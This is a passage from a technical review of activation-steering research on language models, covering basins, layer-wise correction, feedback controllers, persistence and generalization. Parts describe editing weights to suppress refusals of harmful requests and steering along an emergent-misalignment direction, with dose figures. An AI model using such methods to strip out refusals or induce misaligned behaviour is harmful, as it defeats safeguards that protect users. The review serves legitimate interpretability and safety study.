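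Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used an averaged Jacobian to steer models toward individual words. They multiplied each word's row of the output matrix by the average Jacobian to get the direction of the downstream minimum-norm step for that word's logit. They also transferred such directions between models. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it to fit Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, and added it to the activations for a photo of a dog. The model then answered "elephant" instead of "dog". An averaged direction can have a clear effect on a new input, but this example doesn't show how often it fails. In the language models, each added vector was as long as a typical activation, so it was far from minimal. Raising the probability of one word is also simpler than changing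 a behavior such as sycophancy.

How gain is measured also matters. In Gemma-4-31B, the final normalization shrinks some coordinates about 30 times as much as others. When *an exploration of the j lens* measured gain before this rescaling, a few directions seemed to dominate, but steering along them had very little effect. MELBO and power steering measure gain by the length of the change at an intermediate layer, so they could also pick directions that have little effect on later layers.

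Minimizing output change instead of length offers some protection against erratic gain. If the average effect on the score must be 1, the average squared effect is 1 plus the variance, so the step with the smallest average squared effect also has the least variable effect. In the example, that step is (0.001, 1.995). The Fisher metric averaged over prompts similarly penalizes squared changes in the whole output. *FishBack* computes its metric separately for each prompt, so its experiments don't test whether the averaged version makes a single vector more reliable.

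Researchers can also check consistency before steering. Braun found that steering tends to be more reliable when the activation differences from the training examples point in similar directions.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether minimum-norm vectors are more fragile than longer ones. Azizi and colleagues studied contrastive vectors, while MELBO and power steering maximize change without a chosen target. A direct test would compare the shortest vector with one whose effect has the same average but varies less across prompts, and count the prompts on which each vector moves the behavior the wrong way relative to the unsteered model.

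## Do later layers undo small perturbations?

A small perturbation may have almost no effect on a language model's behavior, because later layers move the activation back toward where it would have been. A linear model of the network, in which halving a perturbation halves its effect, could therefore underestimate the size of the smallest perturbation that works. Experiments have found this kind of correction in many models, but its strength depends on the perturbation's direction, and a perturbation can also fail for other reasons.

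### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel described the pattern in GPT-2 in a 2024 *Interim research report*. Later that year, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied it in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", and recorded the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

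A + t(B − A)

and measured how far the model's final activation moved as t rose from 0 to 1. For this pair it barely moved at first, jumped near the middle, then barely moved again. The flat stretches are called stable regions or activation plateaus. For prompts that differed only slightly in meaning, the output changed at a steady rate, probably because both activations were in the same region.

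Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and with training. Untrained models showed almost no jump, so models learn these regions during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Shinkle and Heimersheim report in *Activation plateaus* (2025), a post, that plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

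A simple formula produces the same pattern. Suppose every layer replaces a feature's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 3s² − 2s³. Scores below 0.5 then move toward 0, and scores above 0.5 move toward 1.

| Score after the push | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
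| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the unsteered score is 0, a push of 0.3 has almost disappeared after four layers, while a push of 0.85 has grown to 1. The slope of the formula at 0 is zero, so a linear model based on the Jacobian at that point predicts that no push has any effect. This is almost correct for the push of 0.3 but completely wrong for the push of 0.85. Real models are much less extreme, but a linear model fitted inside a stable region can similarly underestimate the effect of pushes long enough to leave that region.

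### Which directions get through?

Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature slightly changes the scores of others. To compute with these features, a model needs to suppress these small accidental changes while still responding to real ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether later layers do this.

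They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. The angle at which this change passed a threshold marked the edge of the plateau. They found this edge for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the two parts of a mixed push that just reaches the edge, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone. The edge closely followed the curve

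xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture breaks through at the same rescaled length as a push along one direction. If p is larger, the model is more sensitive to pure directions than to mixtures of them, so an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to break through. The last column of the table gives this factor for six kinds of direction.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra length for an even mixture |
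|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (mean difference between matched texts, such as "he" and "she" sentences) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO vectors | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Mean difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

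The comparison between the two kinds of mean difference is the most informative because they differ only in whether the texts share a contrast in meaning. Contrastive directions also had a mean p above 2 in five other models, and p fell steadily toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the contrastive ones.

The preference for pure directions is real but small for pairs, and it would matter more for a push spread over many features. If the same formula holds for a hundred equally sensitive features, an even push along all of them has to be 49% longer than a push along one. Minimum-norm solutions tend to spread a push over every direction that contributes to the score, so they could lose some of their advantage.

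The true p may be higher, since a steering vector only approximates the model's own feature. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions about 37 degrees away. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus might reflect a general robustness to perturbation rather than the correction of errors between features. The difference between kinds of direction would remain under either explanation.

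### Measuring basins with circles

A stable region tells us that the output changes little, but not what the layers do to nearby activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured this by passing whole circles of activations through a block of layers. Each circle is centered on zero and goes through a real activation h:

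point at angle θ = ‖h‖ (ĥ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here ĥ is h scaled to length 1, and u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. Every point has the same length as h, so only the direction varies. The researchers computed how fast the block's output moves as θ changes. If points one degree apart produce outputs 0.1 apart in one place and 0.5 apart in another, the layers spread activations five times as much in the second place.

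A basin is a stretch of low speed between two peaks. The measurements compare places on the same circle, so they show that points within a basin end up closer together than points elsewhere, but not whether those points end up closer than they started.

In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations lay in basins, and a circle through two of them usually crossed a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and covariance as the natural ones mostly shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahalanobis distance cannot make this distinction because it uses only the average and covariance, which were the same for both groups.

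The evidence that layers repair artificial activations is less direct. Natural activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. After more layers, the artificial ones began to grow at close to the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that they had moved into more natural regions. This is plausible, but two activations can grow at the same rate without being close together.

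### Refusal and language basins

Steering may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the team looked along a refusal vector, the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, and found two basins at many tokens. The model's activations lay in one basin when it explained why the sky is blue and in the other when it refused to help poison someone. When the team pushed only the first token of the answer about the sky into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens tended to lie in that basin without any further push. The team demonstrated this on only a couple of requests, so the result doesn't show how often the method works.

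To study languages, the team averaged Llama's layer 16 activations over Wikipedia articles for each of English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between averages as steering vectors. Each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. As an English activation moved along the Chinese vector, the next token stayed English until the activation crossed into the neighboring basin, where the token became Chinese.

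The distance to that basin varies between tokens, so a fixed strength is too weak for some and too strong for others. The team's adaptive method finds the basin containing the current activation and pushes the activation to the point of lowest speed in the next basin, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged. If there is no other basin (under 0.5% of cases), it uses a fixed strength.

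The table shows how often the most likely next token was in the wrong or right script. The remaining tokens were neutral, such as punctuation. Each test set had 10,000 tokens. The team tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, not on the web text. The oracle tries different strengths for each token and keeps the one that works best.

| Strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web text: not Chinese | Web text: Chinese |
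|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference between averages | 17.16% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| One tuned strength | 11.18% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

The adaptive method closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. The basins therefore contain useful information about how far to push, mostly when there is no matching text to tune on. The test checks only the script of a single next token, so a nonsensical Chinese continuation counts as much as a fluent one.

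### Is it enough to cross the boundary?

A minimum-norm rule would stop as soon as the activation enters the new basin, and the artificial example above shows why this could be a mistake. A push to 0.52 lands just over the boundary and reaches only 0.60 four layers later. If a disturbance lowers the starting value by 0.05, to 0.47, the activation drifts back toward 0. A push to 0.9 leaves a margin of safety, since it can lose the same amount and still end at 1. Layers enlarge small differences near a boundary and shrink them near the low point of a basin.

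The language results fit this reasoning but don't confirm it. Finlayson and colleagues compared the low point with a fixed strength but didn't test a version that stops just past the barrier. That version might have done worse, or equally well with shorter pushes. The oracle's lead shows that the low point isn't the best place to stop for every token.

### One strong push or many weak ones

The usual way to make a model refuse is to add a weak vector at every token of the request and response. Finlayson and colleagues added a stronger vector at a single token and suggest that this is less intrusive. Whether it is smaller depends on the measure. If the weak vector has length 1 and the text has 100 tokens, a single vector of length 4 is a larger change at its token but a smaller one when lengths are summed over all tokens (4 versus 100).

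| Measure | Length 1 at 100 tokens | Length 4 at one token |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any activation | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of squared lengths | 100 | 16 |
| Combined length | 10 | 4 |
| Tokens changed | 100 | 1 |

Minimizing squared length normally favors many small pushes over one large one, but only if the small ones add up to the same effect. Here the single push is enough because the model continues the refusal it has started to write, though models can also recover from steering as they write (see the next section). If small pushes at each token stay inside the original basin, adding more may have very little effect.

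A limit on the change to each activation would rule out the single push, even though it uses less than a fifth of the energy. The right limit depends on what causes the harm, because one large push may make a token incoherent, while a hundred small ones can slightly distort every word.

### Pushes that fade from layer to layer

Layers partly cancel one another even without steering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. Strengthening or weakening one layer's addition changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.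 The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network.

Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to identify some directions that the layer cancels completely and a smaller number that it reinforces. They suggest that this is why steering often needs such large vectors, but they did not test this explanation by steering. A linear model can represent a correction that is proportional to the perturbation. If a layer removes a fifth of every perturbation in some direction, an accurate Jacobian includes the resulting gain of 0.8.

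The effects of some steering vectors fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a vector taken from a linear probe changed the probe's reading at the steered layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. When steering was applied over a range of layers, the effect lasted through to the output. *CircuitSteer* adds its vectors at many layers for the same reason. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in text over repeated passes. It steered the model's internal estimate of how far this process had progressed. After steering at layer 6, probes in the last layers gave almost the same readings as without steering, except when the target was extreme. We'd expect this if small pushes stay within a basin and large ones leave it.

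Other steering vectors persist through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer to improve reasoning. The vectors performed about equally well, and most caused a similar shift in the final layer's activation. The difference may come from how the vectors were made. Training tests a vector's effect on the output, so it can find directions that later layers preserve, whereas a probe finds directions that are easy to read at its own layer, whether or not later layers use them.

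### Why proportional corrections fall short

Steering at every layer can replace what earlier layers removed, but it may still stop short of the target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* explains why with a formula for the error e, the average difference between desired and actual activations:

e(k+1) = A(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

Here u is the push, A is the average Jacobian and w is a disturbance. The disturbance appears because prompts differ in both their Jacobians and their errors, so the average error doesn't follow the average Jacobian exactly.

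Ordinary steering at each layer amounts to a proportional controller, which pushes against the error by K times its size. Suppose A = 1, K = 0.5 and w = 0.1. Each layer halves the error and then adds 0.1, so the error settles at 0.2. It can't settle at zero, because the push would then be zero too and nothing would oppose the disturbance. Raising K to 1 lowers the remaining error to 0.1. Raising it to 1.8 lowers the error to 0.06, but makes it swing back and forth before it settles.

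The integral term adds a push proportional to the sum of all past errors. This sum keeps changing until the error is zero, by which point it supplies a constant push of 0.1 that cancels the disturbance. In a real model, it can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a push at that layer can produce. The sum also takes time to shrink, which causes overshoot. With an integral weight of 0.2 in the example, an error that starts at 1 falls to −0.4 before settling. The derivative term reduces overshoot by weakening the push when the error is already falling quickly.

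In both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an untrained 150-layer model, the error settled above zero with proportional steering and close to zero with the integral term. The next table shows the effect on toxic continuations. Computing the vectors in sequence means measuring each layer's error after steering the layers before it.

| Model | Unsteered | Proportional, computed separately | Proportional, computed in sequence | PID, computed in sequence |
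|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 1.12% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.78% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Taking earlier steering into account helped more than the integral and derivative terms did. The gain from those terms is also uncertain, because results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs. The method borrows from feedback control, but it uses feedback only when computing the vectors from average activations. When the model generates text, each layer adds a fixed vector, so the method can't correct the error on an individual prompt.

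### Taking the vector out again

If adding a steering vector at an early layer starts a lasting change in the computation, steering should still work when the vector is removed a few layers later. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. They used function vectors, built from the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating words into Spanish.

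The test covered 14 vectors, seven each in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For all 14, removing the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless it was removed at a late layer. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was removed at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Unrelated comparison vectors could also influence the answer after removal, from layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so a surviving effect does not necessarily mean that the model had taken up the task.

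It would be easy to read this as proof that later layers undo the push, but the arithmetic points elsewhere. Suppose the layers between the two points turn the push v into Jv. Subtracting v leaves

Jv − v

If those layers had canceled the perturbation, Jv would be zero and −v would remain, which should steer the model the opposite way. If they had doubled it, v would remain and steering should still work. If they had passed it on unchanged, nothing would remain. The results fit this last case best. The vector seems to have stayed in the residual stream until late layers used it.

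Very long vectors may survive where short ones would not, and these were 77 times as long as the natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In one task per model, Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length. The vectors' effect, measured as a share of the effect of restoring the right activation at every later layer, fell from 54% to 0.7% in Qwen and from 82% to 1.7% in Llama. A purely proportional effect would have fallen to 0.7% and 3.2%, which is within the margin of error in both models, so the drop doesn't establish a plateau.

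Replacing the last token's activation at one layer with the one from a correct prompt had almost no effect either. Error correction may be the reason, but the earlier tokens still held misleading examples, and attention in later layers could have brought that information back.

These results weaken the case for pushing early. In the two-layer example of minimum-energy control, an early push could be small because the next layer doubled it. In Shih and colleagues' tests, the early and middle layers don't seem to have amplified the vector in any way that helped the task. Any amplification came from late layers and would also apply to a push added just before them. Because activations grow with depth, that later push would also be smaller relative to the activation it changes. A controller with accurate Jacobians could account for this, but one that relies on an average gain from early layers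 to the output may overestimate how much an early push will grow on the current prompt.

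## Does the effect last through long outputs and further training?

A perturbation that persists to the last layer has affected one token, and an answer may have hundreds more. The text can drift away from the target even while steering continues, and the model's own off-topic text can prompt it to return to the user's question. Further training can also change the weights that steering relied on. A minimum-norm rule based only on the current token does not account for these effects, so it may select a perturbation that soon stops working.

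### Recovery in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability. At every token of the answer, they added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B, steered toward body positions, began its answer about probability with standing, sitting and lying down. While the steering was still active, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. The researchers call this recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance.

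The steering strength for each feature was set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of the 4,877. Each of the four smaller Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models improved on its first attempt in this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These rates count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so.

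In a separate test that used the same steering strength for every feature, recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength, where it occurred in 1.0% of answers. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover. Choosing the smallest perturbation that changes the answer could therefore put steering in the range where recovery is most likely, though still rare.

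Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the perturbation itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers and let the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering made recovery rarer and less successful. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2 to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

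It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. Under steering, text that followed a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening, its continuation scored 30.4, up from 8.7 without one. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they selected episodes in which the model had recovered, which probably inflates the 54.5.

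### Steering that did not wear off

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) found no such recovery. VERS shortens the reasoning a model writes before its answer by making the model less likely to doubt its own work. It uses two trained networks, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds an activation from a description. Vitenko took descriptions of activations from moments when the model was about to check a result, and edited them to predict the next step of the solution instead of the check. The steering direction is the average change that these edits produced in the rebuilt activation.

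To test persistence, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break on 120 mathematics questions. Each perturbation had the same norm as the activation it changed. The table shows how many paragraphs began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify".

| Position in the answer | Unsteered | Steered | Random push of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
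| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99 to 100% of the detected doubt at every position. This is compatible with the results for Llama-3.3-70B because the experiments put the models in different situations. An answer about body positions contains an obvious mistake, while a solution without "Wait" may have nothing to correct. VERS also suppresses the phrases that McKenzie and colleagues count as signs of recovery. The models differ greatly in size, and VERS applied steering at only 3 to 5% of tokens instead of all of them.

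The doubt detector also recognizes only English. On competition problems, the same model switched to Chinese in 37% of steered answers, and in one example a model that couldn't use the English words continued its checks in Chinese. So steering removed nearly all English expressions of doubt, but some checking may have continued without them.

Repeated pushes could also build up. A transformer computes vectors called keys and values from each token's activations and stores them for attention to use at later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that small changes can compound across layers and tokens until they damage the text. Vitenko tested this by running 789 finished answers through the model twice, with and without steering. Just after a steered paragraph break, the probability of the next token changed by a median factor of 793. Elsewhere, 99.1% of probabilities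 changed by about 20% or less. The stored changes had almost no lasting effect, so the persistence came from pushing again at each break. Steering at every token might still cause a buildup.

### Choosing when to push

If the text drifts only now and then, pushing at every token is wasteful. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the strength of the push and the share of tokens that may receive one, then ask which tokens to choose. Their trajectory-aware method, CLABS, measures how far the current activation's score falls short of a target. It also keeps a running error:

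ē(t) = 0.8 ē(t−1) + 0.2 e(t)

Here e(t) is the shortfall at token t, in standard deviations. The running error reflects roughly the last five tokens. The probability of a push is

p(t) = p₀ + e(t) + 0.2 ē(t)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, with p₀ set to meet the budget. PID Steering adds up errors over layers, whereas CLABS does so over tokens.

If the score has been on target and then falls 0.3 short at a single token, the probability of a push rises by 0.31. If the shortfall has lasted for many tokens, the probability rises by 0.36. CLABS is therefore more likely to push during sustained drift, but at these settings the current token matters far more than the history.

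The results show a similar balance, with most of the benefit coming from steering the tokens that were off target. With half the tokens steered, choosing them at random lowered Gemma-2-2B's toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current shortfall lowered it by 0.21, and adding the running error lowered it by 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs.

Timing also affected fluency. When the same model answered ordinary instructions, steering a random half of the tokens raised perplexity from 23.0 to 30.2. CLABS, with the same budget and nominal strength, raised it to only 23.9. Interventions of the same nominal size can therefore reduce fluency by very different amounts. The actual changes to the activations may have differed somewhat, because the method rescales each steered activation and caps its score. The answers were at most 256 tokens long, so the experiments provide little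 evidence about drift over thousands of tokens.

Decaying steering uses a fixed schedule instead. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, sets the strength at token t, counting from zero, to

α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the steering strength is 400 at the first token, 79 at the second, 25 at the third and about 1 by the eighth. Steering at a constant high strength had made the model repeat "Since" over and over.

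Decaying steering raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 22.3% to 49.1%. Adding just the word "to" after the question gave 48.7%. The steering seems to have worked mainly by determining how the answer began, and the model then continued from its own words. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 69.6%.

### The smallest push and the smallest total

If the text carries an effect forward, an early push can replace many later ones. In a simplified version of the model that Eshraghi and colleagues use to analyze CLABS, each token keeps 90% of the previous token's score and adds its own push. The score starts at zero and has to average 1 over ten tokens.

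| Plan | Largest push | Sum of lengths | Sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pushes of 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Pushes that shrink from 0.32 to 0.05 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| One push at the first token | 1.54 | 1.5 | 2.36 |
| Smallest step that brings each token's score to 1 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.09 |

Equal pushes minimize the largest push but have the highest total length. A single push at the start has the lowest total length, and pushes that shrink over time have the lowest energy. The local minimum-norm rule, in the last row, isn't best by any of these measures.

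If every token has to score at least 1, however, the local rule has the smallest total length and the smallest energy, because a score above 1 at one token is wasted. This requirement makes sense for toxicity, where one bad sentence matters, but an average may be enough for a formal tone.

The right plan also depends on how much of the effect carries over from one token to the next. If none of the previous score carried over, an early push would have no advantage. Xie's results suggest that the effect of choosing the first word can carry over strongly. Vitenko found almost no carryover through the stored keys and values, but both runs used the same text, so the test excluded any effect that passes through the words.

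*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* proposes editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt. Every later token can attend to the edited version, so the method could be counted as a single edit or as a continuing influence, which makes the size of the perturbation even harder to measure. Penalties on output change also have to account for length, because MISVO's guarantee weakens as the number of steered tokens grows.

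### Do weaker pushes fade sooner?

None of these experiments directly tests whether a perturbation's size affects how long its effect lasts. McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength, but weaker steering also derailed fewer answers. To isolate size, they would have needed to compare a short vector and a long one with the same initial effect. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed, while Xie compared schedules that differed in both timing and total size.

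Vitenko's comparison of strengths comes closest to answering this question, and its results favor gentler steering. On 400 mathematics questions, pushes with half the activation's norm removed 83% of detected doubt, compared with 90% for pushes with the full norm. The weaker pushes shortened answers almost as much (30% against 32%), and accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.1. But the comparison doesn't separate early paragraphs from late ones, so the weaker push's effect could have faded over the course of an answer. Even the half-strength push was large compared with most steering.

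### When later training changes the weights

Engineers can also build steering into a model's weights, so that it needs no intervention while the model runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

Here d is the unit-length steering direction. With a = 1, the edited matrix's output has no component along d. Values of a between 0 and 1 weaken the feature, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it.

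They used this to suppress refusals and, separately, to shorten answers in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained the edited models further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded answers that a separate model rated highly. The table shows averages over the five models.

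| Measure | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Suppression of refusals lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves the effect better. Glass and colleagues think the training content matters most. The supervised data included refusals but few examples that directly encouraged long answers, and the shortening effect lasted better on average. They didn't vary the share of refusals to test this explanation.

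Refusals returned even though further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. Training changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the new pattern was almost at right angles to the one the edit had removed (average cosine 0.07). The models evidently came to produce refusals in another way, which the experiments don't identify. An engineer who checked only the weights would therefore wrongly conclude that the steering still worked.

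Some of the effect remained even where refusals seemed to have returned completely. In SOLAR-10.7B, the refusal rate was 60% originally, 4% after the edit and 62% after supervised fine-tuning. But the same training raised the unedited model's rate to 79%, so the edit still lowered refusals by 17 percentage points.

The study also provides weak evidence that smaller edits are less durable. Glass and colleagues completely removed the refusal direction from the three Llama models, which kept 38 to 56% of the effect after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B and SOLAR received partial edits and kept 15% and none of the effect, respectively, by the study's measure. But no model received both kinds of edit, so the difference may come from the models rather than the edits.

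## Does a minimal perturbation found on some prompts work on others?

Engineers usually build a steering vector on one set of prompts and use it on others. How much must generalize depends on what they minimized. A vector optimized for a single prompt and used only on that prompt doesn't need to generalize. A fixed vector must work on untested prompts without any change in direction or length. A rule such as LiSeCo's computes a new step for every activation, but its probe and target come from the training examples and must remain valid on other prompts.

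### Vectors that work on average

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using one Llama and one Qwen model. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that shows the behavior, and measured how this difference changed as they raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets, the difference fell instead of rising for almost half of the questions. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so unfamiliar text was not the cause.

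The answer format explained part of the problem. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", matched the behavior equally often, but a vector could still work much better when, for example, the matching answer was "B". The favored label differed between datasets.

They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steering was somewhat weaker on average, but it generally still worked well on datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so steering could still fail on individual questions. Vectors also tended to transfer better between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is inconvenient because people often steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

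### What predicts reliability

Braun looked for the cause in the training activations, using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets. None of the seven kinds of training prompts Braun tried, some with instructions or worked examples, solved the problem. Depending on the kind, 29 to 43% of test answers moved the wrong way. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50%. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions (cosines of 0.07 to 0.86), yet they mostly worked and failed on the same datasets.

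Two measurements predicted which datasets would steer well. One is the average cosine between each example's activation difference and the mean difference. The other projects the activations onto the steering direction and compares the distance between the two groups with their spread:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √( ½(var⁺ + var⁻) )

Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way shifts.

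Disagreement between examples also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Individual differences were about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences all have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the mean of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. A short contrastive vector may be a sign of inconsistent examples rather than an efficient direction.

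More examples would not have helped much. For most datasets, the vector computed from 150 examples already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector computed from 500. Braun concludes that many behaviors cannot be captured well by any single vector.

Braun trained two kinds of classifier on the same activations, and both separated the groups almost perfectly, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labeling, so a perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that a direction is useful for steering.

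Another predictor of steering success is whether a concept's direction lines up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calls this linear accessibility. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts, its rank correlation with the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering did not work for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output.

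*What Can We Actually Steer?* tested 50 behaviors and found no relationship between steering success and the distance between the two groups of activations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because distance alone doesn't measure the spread within each group. The study also scored how strongly the steered text showed a trait, which depends partly on how strongly the model showed it before steering.

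### Can one strength suit every prompt?

Even a reliable direction needs different strengths on different prompts. Suppose a vector raises the wanted answer's logit, relative to the unwanted answer's, by 2 per unit of strength on every prompt. Making the two logits equal takes a strength of 0.5 on a prompt where the unwanted answer leads by 1, and 2.5 on a prompt where it leads by 5. The smallest strength that works on the first prompt is therefore too weak for the second, and using the second prompt's strength on both gives the first five times what it needs.

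Braun considers strength a lesser problem than direction. The lengths of the activation differences, relative to their average, varied about as much in datasets that steered well as in those that didn't, so this variation can't explain why some datasets are harder to steer. But these lengths measure the distance between a prompt's two possible answers, not how close the model is to changing its answer.

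*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that the usable range can be narrow. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper compares the effects of adding a direction associated with this tendency, at increasing strengths, with those of adding random vectors of equal length.

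| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Doubling the dose from 0.15 to 0.30 made misaligned answers about 150 times as common. A dose just large enough to change the most susceptible answers would leave most others unchanged. A dose of 0.50 made nearly all the text incoherent.

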